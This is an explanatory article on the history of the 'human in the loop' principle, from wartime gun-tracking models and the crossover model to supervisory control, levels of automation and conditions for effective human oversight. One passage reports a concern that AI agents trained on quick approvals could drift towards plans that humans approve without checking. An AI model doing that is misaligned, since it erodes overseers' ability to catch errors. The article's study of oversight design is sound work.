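# Human in the loop: the history of a principle in automation and AI, and why practice lagged behind it

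## What "human in the loop" means and when it is a working control

An automated system has a "human in the loop" when it depends on a person's input before its action or output takes effect. Engineers first used the term for a person who closed a control loop, for instance by watching a dial and moving a lever. It has since become a safety principle in laws, ethics codes and company policies, under which a person is supposed to review what software proposes before it affects anyone. Promising a review does not ensure that the reviewer can catch a mistake, and much of the principle's history concerns that gap.

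### The loop and the person's place in it

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off. The heater changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. Engineers call this feedback, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site to a control textbook, defines as an interaction in which connected systems influence each other. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle and open when something breaks the cycle. A heater on a timer runs open loop because the room's temperature doesn't affect when it switches on or off. If a person reads a thermometer and turns a knob to control the heater, the loop is closed and has a human in it.

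When a person controls a room's heating by hand, others can tell if they stop because the room gets cold. Most modern systems described as having a "human in the loop" don't make a lapse so obvious. The loop is now often a decision procedure in which software proposes something and a person responds, and that person can stop paying attention for months without any visible change.

Take an insurer whose software reads claims and proposes which ones to refuse. The insurer could place a clerk in three positions:

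- In the loop: no refusal leaves the office until the clerk approves it.
- On the loop: refusals go out by themselves each evening, and the clerk watches the list and can pull one back before then.
- Out of the loop: refusals go out as soon as the software produces them, and nobody can stop one in time.

The words "in time" matter. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" have long been used in the debate over robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counted a weapon under very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop.

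### Three jobs with one name

The phrase also covers jobs that have little in common. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace them to separate fields. In aviation, the human in the loop must prevent harm, as a pilot does when watching an autopilot. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential act. In machine learning, the human supplies data to train a model, for example by labelling the pictures a program classifies with the least confidence (active learning).

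Labelling is a poor fit for the definition at the top of this section. A labeller's mistake damages some later version of the model, but the labeller doesn't approve individual outputs before they are used. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a human in the loop even if the only people involved sorted training examples months before it had any customers.

Mitchell and colleagues care about the overlap because of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. A single user ends up with all three jobs: they should spot danger, must click to permit the next step, and may produce training data with every click. Mitchell and colleagues say this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving but stop looking closely at what they approve. They add that if developers treat quick approvals as evidence of good work, training could push agents towards plans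 that are easy to approve without much checking. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

### Gates and switches

Suppose the insurer changes one setting, so that a refusal the clerk has not acted on by evening goes out instead of waiting. The clerk's screen and working day look the same. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that such a change alters the kind of human involvement, whereas older scales of automation show it only as a step to the next level. Before the change, the clerk's role was constitutive, meaning that the process could not produce a decision without it. Afterwards it is corrective, meaning that the process reaches a decision by default and the clerk can only prevent, modify or override it. They compare the constitutive person to a gate and the corrective person to a switch.

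Anyone can apply the test to a product by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if the product then produces no output, even if the sign-off is routine, and is at best on the loop if the output appears anyway.

A person's role can differ from one function of a machine to the next. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is a gate for that function. The same car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is a switch for routing. Its emergency brake acts too fast for the driver to correct it live, though the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count both setting limits in advance and reading the logs afterwards as on-the-loop involvement, which is a looser use of the term than the definition above. A manager who reads last week's refusals can change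 what the software does next week, but can't stop the letters that have already been sent.

A process can require a person's approval without benefiting from that person's judgement. Baum and Laux say that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. They also treat oversight as a corrective role by definition, because an overseer stands outside the process. That seems partly a matter of stipulation. A pharmacist who must sign a prescription can surely also check the dose, and Baum and Laux allow one person to be both in the loop and an overseer, though they warn about conflicts of interest.

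### How much the person can add

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human-in-the-loop arrangements by what the person can contribute to the result. It models them as oracle machines, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program, T, that can pause, send a question to an outside source, f, and continue with whatever answer it receives. Here T is the software and f is the person, whose answers the developer cannot predict.

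Only some questions matter. Chiodo and colleagues call a question a "real query" if different answers leave different sets of possible outputs open. A question whose every answer leads to the same set does not count. Nor does the option of stopping the program with no output. They then count the real queries, and illustrate the three resulting cases with a route planner:

- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. The planner offers one route and the driver takes it or ignores it. What the planner computes is fixed without the driver.
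- An endpoint action has exactly one, at the very end, and the person's answer is the output. The planner lists several routes and the driver picks one. Mathematicians call this structure a many-one reduction.
- Involved interaction has more than one, with no limit fixed in advance (a Turing reduction). The driver says they want to visit a sibling. The planner asks when, then what they need to bring, then who is coming, and each answer shapes the next question. It may end by recommending the train.

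This does not exactly match the distinction between gates and switches. Chiodo and colleagues identify trivial monitoring with being on the loop, yet a clerk whose approval is compulsory is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, even if the clerk can only release or block the software's answer. Baum and Laux's test depends on whether the process needs the person, while Chiodo and colleagues' scheme depends on whether the person can change the content of the result. Whether the insurance clerk can do that depends on what "reject" does. If rejecting a refusal means the insurer pays the claim, the clerk is choosing between two results and performs an endpoint action. If it only leaves the claim pending, the clerk is a trivial monitor, even though the clerk's approval is compulsory.

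Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is feasible, because more real queries give the person more chances to bring in values and notice trouble, and each question reveals a little of what the program is doing. Their mathematics gives this preference only limited support, since it shows what an arrangement permits if the person answers, not whether a tired person answers the fortieth question with care. They list fatigue and accumulating bias among the ways involved interaction fails, and concede that a long exchange makes it harder to say afterwards whose decision caused the harm.

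Their own example shows how far people are from oracles. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are formally equivalent to one choice from a menu of 1,048,576 options, but a person can manage only the questions. Verification is also awkward, because showing how much a human contributes requires an analysis of the whole process, while showing that one is present takes no effort.

### Four conditions, and a clerk who loses them

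Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of the job. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They name four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help.
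- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which takes attention and a sound state of mind.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests suitable weight while doing so.

On this account, a person's oversight is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition of moral responsibility that consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so they can summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An uncomfortable consequence for employers is that a reviewer who could not see the relevant facts, or could not act on them, is not morally responsible for a missed error, even if they signed the form.

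In the insurance clerk's case, the software has proposed refusing a claim for a knee operation because it matched the claim to an old policy that had lapsed, although the patient has a current one. No refusal can go out without the clerk's approval. If the clerk opens the file, sees the current policy and rejects the refusal, the insurer pays. A working control is review that demonstrably catches and corrects errors because the reviewer has the information, time, authority and motive to do so. The insurer has one if it can show that its clerks regularly correct errors in this way.

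The clerk lacks causal power if the reject button only returns the file to the queue, where the software proposes the same refusal the next morning, and the only way to close the file is to approve the refusal. The clerk can delay the letter but cannot get the patient's operation paid for. Sterz and colleagues call this sort of choice a pseudo-option.

Suppose instead that the button works, but the screen shows only a claim number and the words "cover lapsed". The policy is in a database that the clerk can't log in to. The clerk can overturn any refusal but has no basis for choosing this one over another.

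Too little time can undermine a review much as a missing file can. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops recorded how people approached the work and how it felt, so they provide little evidence of how many errors such a reviewer would miss.

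The loss of self-control is harder to notice. Suppose the clerk has the full file and the working button again, but has been reviewing claims for six hours. The software has been right about every claim so far that day, and by the time the knee operation comes up, the clerk is clicking at a steady rhythm and thinking about dinner. This can happen to a clerk who isn't lazy. Sterz and colleagues make the same point with someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

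When fitting intentions are missing, the clerk sees the mistake but approves the file anyway, because every rejection requires a written justification, an approval requires none, and the clerk's bonus depends on the number of files closed. Sterz and colleagues note that a duty to explain themselves can make reviewers more careful, but it can also discourage them from overriding the software if only overrides trigger a report.

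In all four versions, the insurer's records show that a named employee reviewed the refusal and approved it. The clerk was a gate each time, because the letter could not have gone out without that approval. This is nominal review, which exists on paper or on screen but lacks one or more of the conditions. An auditor who checks only that there was a reviewer will always pass it.

The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, so they are more useful for explaining why a review fails than for certifying that one works. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much a given setting requires. Chiodo and colleagues object that such accounts stay abstract and do not distinguish between arrangements. The objection is fair, because a clerk who answers a dozen questions about a claim needs different support from one who has only a single button to press.

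In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a more practical standard, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An insurer could partly measure this by planting known wrong refusals in the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk stops. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such planted errors, which they call canaries, for overseeing AI agents.

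### Endorsement and adoption

An organisation endorses human review when it publicly commits to it in a policy or product description, and a legislature does so when it writes review into law. Adoption means building and running a working control, which requires staff time, access to files and a willingness to let clerks overrule the software. Endorsement takes only a sentence, and nothing forces adoption to follow. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

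An organization is lagging when it has endorsed the principle but not adopted it. If the insurer announces in January that a person reviews every refusal, it has endorsed the principle. It adopts the principle when its clerks can stop the knee-operation letter and the insurer can show that they do stop letters like it. Until then it is lagging, even if a clerk has approved every refusal since the announcement. An insurer that never promised any review may be reckless, but it is not lagging in this sense. An insurer whose clerks demonstrably stop most of the wrong refusals but miss a few is not lagging either, since a control can work without being perfect.

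## The human operator as part of a control loop, 1940s to 1960s

The engineers who first studied people in control loops looked at tasks where a lapse of attention was immediately visible. In the Second World War, if a soldier tracking an aircraft for an antiaircraft battery stopped turning the control, the crosshair slid off the target. The engineers wanted to describe that soldier in the same terms they used for a motor or an amplifier.

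### Why engineers modelled the gunner

*A Study of Antiaircraft Tracking* (Atanasoff, Gaskill and colleagues, 1945) described a typical antiaircraft installation, which needed three people to follow a target. One kept a telescope's crosshair on the aircraft in azimuth (the horizontal angle), another did the same in elevation, and the third worked a range finder. The paper called their role "essentially that of a servo-mechanism", a device that measures the gap between where something is and where it should be, and reduces it towards zero. Atanasoff and colleagues did not think people were especially good in this role, and noted that a man was much less efficient than an electrical or mechanical servo at an older gunnery job, matching one pointer to another. People still operated the telescopes because no machine could easily match the human eye, and because they could use discernment to do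 some things that a servo could not.

Engineers designing a control loop need to know the properties of each component, but before the war, describing a human operator in this way had seemed hopeless. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote an earlier British report that judged a mathematical treatment of piloted flight "almost impossible" because pilots changed their rules for handling from one aircraft to the next, perhaps without noticing. McRuer and Krendel thought a bigger obstacle was the lack of a quantitative theory of feedback. That theory matured in the early 1940s, when armies were also acquiring complex weapons that needed a human operator.

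In the United States, the National Defense Research Committee, founded in 1940, paid for much of the work on aiming guns. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996) reports that this work included psychological models of operators. The title comes from George Philbrick of the committee's fire-control group, who wrote in 1945 that in tracking "the alignment error serves as datum for its own annihilation", meaning that the operator uses the aiming error to correct the aim.

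McRuer and Krendel credit the pioneering measurements to Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at the British firm Metropolitan-Vickers. *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain* records that Tustin was lecturing on the design of gun controls in 1942. In experiments published in 1947, he recorded how operators moved the handle of a power-driven gun and compared the movement with the aiming error they could see. He hoped the relationship would be roughly linear, so that the existing theory of automatic servos would cover people too.

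A linear rule approximated the relationship closely enough to be useful. In this rule, the speed of the handle depended on the size of the error and how fast it was changing, after a short delay while the signal passed through the nerves. Real movements departed from the rule because they were jerky and seemed to vary haphazardly. Tustin also showed that the delay alone limits how accurately anyone can track, however skilled.

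Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, considered the jerkiness fundamental. He thought a tracker corrects in separate steps, finishing each before starting the next. Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, places Craik in a group that began work in 1939 on equipment for aircraft and armoured vehicles, and that studied questions such as whether a control and its display should move in the same direction. The equations that engineers later adopted mostly treat the operator as responding continuously rather than in steps.

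Atanasoff and colleagues at Iowa State College built a "job miniature". An electric current that imitated the motion of a passing aircraft pushed a spot of light along a scale, and the subject turned a knob to bring the spot back to the centre line. Nobody told the subjects that they were doing a gunner's job. The team first supposed that the error grows in proportion to the speed at which the subject has to turn the control. They suspected that this was too simple and that a proper description would need a time delay and a random element, both of which Tustin found. They also advised designers to use small finger knobs, which suited the fine muscles of the hand better than the large handwheels then in use.

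Aircraft cockpits gave further evidence that an operator's errors depend on the equipment. Roscoe recounts that wartime accident reports increasingly blamed "pilot error". In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist serving with the US Army Air Forces, looked into why crews of three types of aircraft often raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The two controls were side by side and looked nearly the same. In the C-47, where the controls were apart and worked differently, copilots never made the mistake. Fixing a small rubber-tyred wheel to one control and a wedge to the other ended the errors.

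### An equation for the operator

In the simplest tracking task, a dot wanders away from a fixed line and the operator uses a stick to move it back. The operator sees only the error, which is the distance between the dot and the line. Engineers call this compensatory tracking. In *Dynamic Response of Human Operators*, McRuer and Krendel (1957) collected the available published and unpublished measurements of people doing such tasks and fitted simple formulas to them.

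They split the operator's response into two parts. The describing function is the part that a linear formula can capture, and the remnant is everything else, including Tustin's haphazard variations. A linear device turns a smooth oscillation into another of the same frequency, changed in size and shifted in time. The describing function gives both changes at each frequency for the linear device whose response is closest to the operator's.

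Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, printed a standard version with typical values. Smith worked for the aerospace company General Dynamics and wrote the volume for NASA under the title *Man in the Loop*. The formula has five parts:

- Gain, K, is how far the operator moves the stick for an error of a given size. Smith's usual range is 1 to 100.
- Delay, τ, is the time it takes for the eye, nerves and brain to start a response, normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.
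- Muscular lag, T_N, reflects the fact that an arm takes time to reach a new position. It varies from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds with the task, though engineers commonly used 0.1.
- Lead, T_L, makes the operator respond to where the error is heading. With a lead of one second, the operator treats an error of 2 degrees that is growing by 1 degree a second as if it were already 3 degrees. The range is 0 to 2.5 seconds.
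- Lag, T_I, does the opposite. The operator smooths the error, following slow trends and giving little weight to quick flutter. The range is 0 to 20 seconds.

Together they give the describing function:

```
Y(jω) = K · e^(−jωτ) · (T_L·jω + 1) / [ (T_I·jω + 1) · (T_N·jω + 1) ]
```

Here ω is the frequency of the oscillation in radians per second and j is the square root of −1. Multiplying a signal by jω gives its rate of change, and dividing by jω adds it up over time. The term e^(−jωτ) delays the signal by τ seconds.

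The operator can do little about the delay but can adjust gain, lead and lag, and Smith says that people do this without conscious effort. They follow a regular order of priorities. They keep the loop stable, then look for good control of slow movements, adding lag if it helps and does no harm at higher frequencies. They add lead where fast movements would otherwise make the loop unstable, then fine-tune to keep the typical error small. The adaptation turned out to be predictable, which answers the prewar objection about adaptable pilots.

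The formula applies only to a steady task with an unpredictable target. Smith warns that it cannot predict the operator's response to a sudden jump. The experimenters kept conditions steady by using a small group of highly trained and motivated subjects. McRuer and Krendel had already cautioned in 1957 that their description became more questionable as tasks became more demanding.

### The crossover model

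In their later report, McRuer and Krendel show the adaptation in recordings of people controlling several simulated machines. In one machine, the position of the stick set the speed of the output, roughly as holding a car's steering wheel over keeps changing the car's heading. A highly trained operator's movements looked like a scaled copy of the error, about 0.14 seconds late. Another machine was more sluggish because the stick set the output's acceleration. With this machine, the same operator responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds. In a third machine, where the stick set the output's position, a less practised subject moved the stick in proportion to the error accumulated over time.

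These look like three different ways of behaving. Writing M for the machine's gain shows what they have in common:

| The stick sets the output's | Machine | Operator | Machine × operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| position | M | K·e^(−jωτ) / (jω) | MK·e^(−jωτ) / (jω) |
| speed | M / (jω) | K·e^(−jωτ) | MK·e^(−jωτ) / (jω) |
| acceleration | M / (jω)² | K·jω·e^(−jωτ) | MK·e^(−jωτ) / (jω) |

The operator supplies whatever the machine lacks, so the two together always take the same form, although the gain and the delay differ from case to case. This is the crossover model:

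```
operator × machine ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ_e) / (jω)
```

The crossover model has only two parameters. The crossover frequency, ω_c, separates disturbances the loop can correct well from those too fast for it. The effective delay, τ_e, combines the nervous delay with the slowness of the muscles. If the nervous delay is 0.2 seconds and the muscles add 0.1, both within Smith's ranges, τ_e is 0.3 seconds.

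Suppose the crossover frequency is 3 radians per second, or about one oscillation every two seconds. For a slow drift at a tenth of that frequency, the correction is about ten times as large as the remaining error, so about a tenth of the drift remains. At the crossover frequency, the correction is as large as the error, and the loop's stability depends on the correction's timing.

Engineers measure timing as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full oscillation. Dividing by jω puts the correction 90 degrees behind. The delay adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees, for a total of about 142 degrees. At 180 degrees the correction would reinforce the error, so the loop has about 38 degrees to spare, which is called the phase margin.

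If a slow display doubles the delay to 0.6 seconds, the delay alone adds 103 degrees of lag, bringing the total to 193. Each correction then comes so late that it makes the error worse, and the dot swings across the line in growing arcs even though the operator is careful and has forgotten nothing. McRuer and Krendel put the limit at ω_c τ_e = π/2, which is a delay of about 0.52 seconds at a crossover frequency of 3.

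The operator can make the loop stable again by responding more gently. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, the crossover frequency has to fall below about 2.6 radians per second for the loop to be stable, and to 1.5 to restore the old margin. At 1.5, the loop lets through about twice as much of a slow drift as before. A designer can calculate this before building anything, which was a large part of the model's appeal. The model also gave engineers a reason to spare operators from supplying much lead, since McRuer and Krendel's recordings showed that supplying it lengthened the delay.

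The model has lasted, but only for a small class of jobs. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual Control Cybernetics*, call it seminal but complain that the field can model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". Drivers see the road ahead and start turning before any error appears, whereas the model's operator can only react. The standard equations also treat a trained operator as unchanging, so they leave out the ability to adapt to changing situations, which Mulder and colleagues point out is often the only reason for keeping a person in the loop.

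### The Fitts list

Equations for the operator could tell a designer how well a person would track. Whether the person should be doing the tracking was a separate question, which engineers call function allocation. The best-known attempt at an answer came from ten psychologists whom the US Air Navigation Development Board paid to plan research on air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, listed what people and the machines of the day each did better:

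| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
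| Judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues qualified their list by saying that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. A designer who followed the list literally, without these qualifications, would automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people.

The main objection to the Fitts list is that people and machines complement each other and should not be ranked on a common scale. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) traces this objection to a 1963 article by Nehemiah Jordan, who accepted every fact in the list. Jordan argued that comparing people with machines requires describing both in the terms used for machines. Once engineers can describe a human task exactly in those terms, they can usually build a machine that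 does it better, so the method ends up leaving no role for the person. Paul Fitts, who edited the 1951 report, had seen the same paradox in 1962, when he called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou defend the list, replying that it names abilities, such as judgement, that nobody in 1951 could describe mechanically, and that saying humans and machines complement each other doesn't tell a designer whether to automate a given function. The second point is good, but the first depends on the state of technology. De Winter and Dodou themselves allowed in 2011 that some of the eleven statements might no longer hold, and machines have since taken over a good deal more of the left-hand column.

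The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a stronger form of the objection in 2002. They argued that giving a function to a machine also creates new work for the person, often watching the machine, and that this work has new weaknesses. The list doesn't mention this problem, but the 1951 report does. Fitts and colleagues thought that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that machines might be better at monitoring. De Winter and Dodou also quote passages from the report that urge great caution about expecting people to take over when an automatic system breaks down, and note that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose their skill at flying by hand.

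Designers could easily use the table and ignore the warnings. Bekey (1969), in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, printed a longer comparison adapted from a 1961 handbook. It includes among human strengths the ability to monitor for rare events, which are too varied for an automatic system to cover. It also notes that boredom and fatigue may degrade human performance. Someone who waits all day for a rare event relies on that ability while boredom and fatigue may be weakening it. Bekey also admitted that government policy, as well as ability, sometimes determined how work was divided.

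### "Man in the loop" in print

Engineers thought of the human operator as part of a control system well before they settled on a phrase for it. Atanasoff and colleagues wrote in 1945 of a human being "in a servo capacity". In the later 1940s Fitts, then head of an Air Force psychology branch, organised a discussion of controls around "the concept of man as a link in a control system". The phrase "man in the loop" appears in the title of Smith's volume, which NASA issued in July 1967. This early use is firmly documented, but there is no good reason to think it was the first. Smith used the phrase on the opening page without explaining it, as if readers already knew it.

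Smith also applied the phrase to a testing method, now usually called human-in-the-loop simulation. Engineers program a computer with the equations of a vehicle's motion, connect it to a mock cockpit and have a trained pilot fly each phase of the mission many times. The pilot grades the handling on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (catastrophic). The engineers then change the instruments and add automatic stabilisation until the grade is 3 or better. If the stabilisation fails, the grade must still be no worse than 6. Simulators of the time could reproduce almost every physical cue except weightlessness, but Smith was unsure how much it mattered that the pilots knew they were safe.

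### The pilot's place in the rocket

Smith examined how to fit a pilot into the control system of a booster rocket. Engineers had developed missiles to fly without anyone aboard and were now, in Smith's word, "de-automating" them so a person could take part. Smith asked how much the person should do, and conceded that the answer "has not always been the product of scientific analysis".

In Smith's account, designers often put a person aboard for a particular task, such as landing the vehicle, and then give that person authority over the whole system "by convention". Command requires enough information to exercise judgement and a means of interrupting any automatic function. These requirements resemble what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. A pilot who interrupts an automatic loop must then be able to run it, which is possible only for someone who was already monitoring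 it. Since the pilot has to behave like an essential part of the loop anyway, designers may as well make the pilot essential. As a result, pilots can end up with jobs that automatic systems could have done efficiently.

The demand for constant monitoring came from research on tracking. An operator who meets unfamiliar dynamics needs time to find the right gain, lead and lag, as much as 15 to 30 seconds by Smith's estimate. In an emergency that can be too long. An operator who has lost control may throw the stick to its extremes in the hope of finding a pattern they recognise, and Smith wrote that failure to find one means disaster.

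Smith considered two places for the pilot. In one, the pilot closes the loop by steering the booster by hand. Smith rated a pilot's ability to keep a rocket stable about all three axes this way as "marginal at best" but thought it might do for emergencies. A pilot in this position cannot be in control in name only. One of the unstable machines in McRuer and Krendel's recordings, if left alone, doubles its deviation about every third of a second, so an operator who stops paying attention finds out almost immediately. By Smith's account, the loop in early aircraft was also unstable without the pilot.

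In the other arrangement, the one Smith developed in detail, the booster is stable and flies itself, and the pilot can monitor, adjust or interrupt it. Strictly speaking, this pilot is on the loop rather than in it, although Smith's title covers both cases. The pilot's participation depends on "operational requirements instead of engineering necessity". Aircraft had already moved in this direction, as the pilot changed from a stabilising element into what Smith called a "systems manager". Engineers came to call this role supervisory control.

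A pilot in this position can stop watching without affecting the rocket's flight until something fails. Smith thought the handover could work if the pilot made the control movements in parallel with the automatic system throughout the flight, including the long stretches when the rocket did not need them.

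## The human operator as supervisor of automation, 1960 to 2000

A pilot can shadow the automatic controls of a booster rocket because the booster burns for only a few minutes, but an operator in a chemical plant would have to do so for a whole shift. From the late 1950s, computers began to take over continuous jobs such as keeping the liquid in a tank at a set level. Thomas Sheridan recounts in *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (2021) that the people who had done those jobs moved to monitoring. Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, spent much of his career working out what the new job consisted of.

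### Licklider's partnership and its alternative

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider saw early that the operator's job could turn out badly. He observed that older machines had extended the operator's arm or eye, whereas people in some of the large computer systems then coming into use were there "more to help than to be helped", and mainly did what designers had found infeasible to automate. He called such systems semi-automatic because their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short.

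Licklider wanted a closer partnership, an idea he based partly on a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of the time he had counted as thinking was spent getting ready to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds. In his "symbiosis", the computer would do the converting and plotting while the person set goals, framed hypotheses and judged results. The two would continually exchange questions and answers, much like what Chiodo and colleagues later called involved interaction.

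Licklider also assigned people the "very-low-probability situations", reasoning that many unlikely events add up to a likely one. If a plant has a thousand possible faults, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day, and they are independent, at least one will occur on about one day in ten. Designers can't write a routine for each, so a person has to handle the rest. This is still a common reason for keeping an operator. But Licklider's person would already be working on the problem when the rare event occurred, whereas the operator of a semi-automatic system might have been watching a steady dial for weeks.

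Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought machines would probably outdo people at most kinds of thinking eventually, though this could take anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

### What a supervisor does

Supervisory control first proved useful for coping with delay. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. With another 0.3 seconds for the operator's own delay, the crossover model implies that someone on Earth steering a lunar machine by hand will make it unstable if they try to correct anything that oscillates faster than about once every 12 seconds. In practice, operators made a small move and waited to see the result. Sheridan reports in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that laboratory experiments had exposed the problem by 1965 and that the Surveyor lunar lander then demonstrated it on a real mission. In 1967 William Ferrell and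 Sheridan proposed putting a computer at the remote end to make the fast corrections there, while the operator sends it goals instead of movements. The operator's orders still arrive late, but the delay no longer destabilises the machine.

Sheridan compared the arrangement to a human supervisor directing a subordinate. He found that it helped even without a delay, because a local computer could react quickly enough to avoid a collision or keep hold of a slipping object.

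*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control in a strict and a looser sense. In the strict sense, one or more people give a computer its starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. In the looser sense, the computer processes data for display and turns the operator's commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback to the operator.

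Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five steps that form a cycle. A mechanical arm in his MIT laboratory in the late 1970s, which could take a nut off a bolt, shows what each involves:

- Planning: the operator works out how the nut will come off and how the computer could tell that it has.
- Teaching, or instructing: the operator moves the arm onto the nut and presses a button to record the position, then records a half turn and a gentle pull. A rule tells the computer what to do next. If the pull meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on, so the arm lets go, takes a new grip and turns again.
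- Monitoring: the operator watches the arm repeat the routine.
- Intervening: the operator presses a stop button or pulls on the hand control to take over.
- Learning: the operator uses what happened to correct the routine, and saves it for the next nut.

The operator was in the loop while teaching the arm, because it did nothing without instructions, and on the loop once it started to turn. Taking over was awkward even with this simple machine, because the arm had moved while the operator's hand control had not, and the two had to match again before the operator could steer.

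Organisations adopted such systems before anyone knew much about designing them. The 1984 volume, edited by Sheridan and Robert Hennessy, came out of a two-day meeting of nine specialists in Florida the year before. The group wrote that engineers knew how to design displays and manual control loops, but were "neophytes" at systems in which a person "nominally directs and oversees" a computer, and knew little about how errors arose between the two. Sheridan and Hennessy said government and industry were installing the technology "whether or not the art and science of design are ready".

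### Ten levels, and two meanings of silence

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways of working on the seabed with remotely controlled vehicles. They did not think anyone could yet build a robot to do such work unaided, so they had to ask how much of each decision to give the computer. Their answer was a scale of ten levels. The original table runs to three pages, and later writers usually print a condensed version like this one:

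| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
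| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Suppose a line has caught on an undersea vehicle. The computer classifies it as old fishing rope and proposes to cut it, but the line is the cable of a scientific instrument. The operator is talking to the ship's crew and doesn't see the proposal.

At level 5, the operator's silence counts as a refusal, so the vehicle stays where it is, the message stays on the screen, and the cable is not cut. At level 6, silence counts as consent, and the vehicle cuts the cable after a 30-second countdown shown in the message.

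Level 6 is sometimes safer than level 5. If the line really is fishing rope and a current is dragging the vehicle towards a wreck, an unanswered request at level 5 could lose the vehicle, while at level 6 the computer would free it without waiting for approval. The designer's choice of level determines whether an inattentive operator will fail to approve a necessary action or fail to veto a harmful one.

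At level 6, the operator's chance to veto a proposal also depends on how long the countdown lasts. Suppose the operator supervises several vehicles, looks at each screen once a minute and needs 20 seconds to judge a proposal. With a 30-second countdown, they must look within the first 10 seconds, and they will do so for about one proposal in six. For the other five, the operator is out of the loop, even though the screen shows a veto button. An 80-second countdown would be long enough for every proposal if no two arrived together.

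The log is also harder to interpret at level 6, because an action with no veto may mean that the operator agreed, was too slow or was out of the room. At level 5 every action at least has an approval, although the operator may have given it without thinking.

The scale's numbering makes this reversal look like one small step among nine. Baum and Laux make a similar complaint about such scales. Sheridan's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2016) explains that the levels were meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. He and William Verplank never intended them as a design guide, though many people looked to them for one. The engineer David Kaber later collected the objections, and EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists several, including that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the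 outcome.

### Grading each stage separately

A single number also leaves out what the computer did before it made its proposal. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

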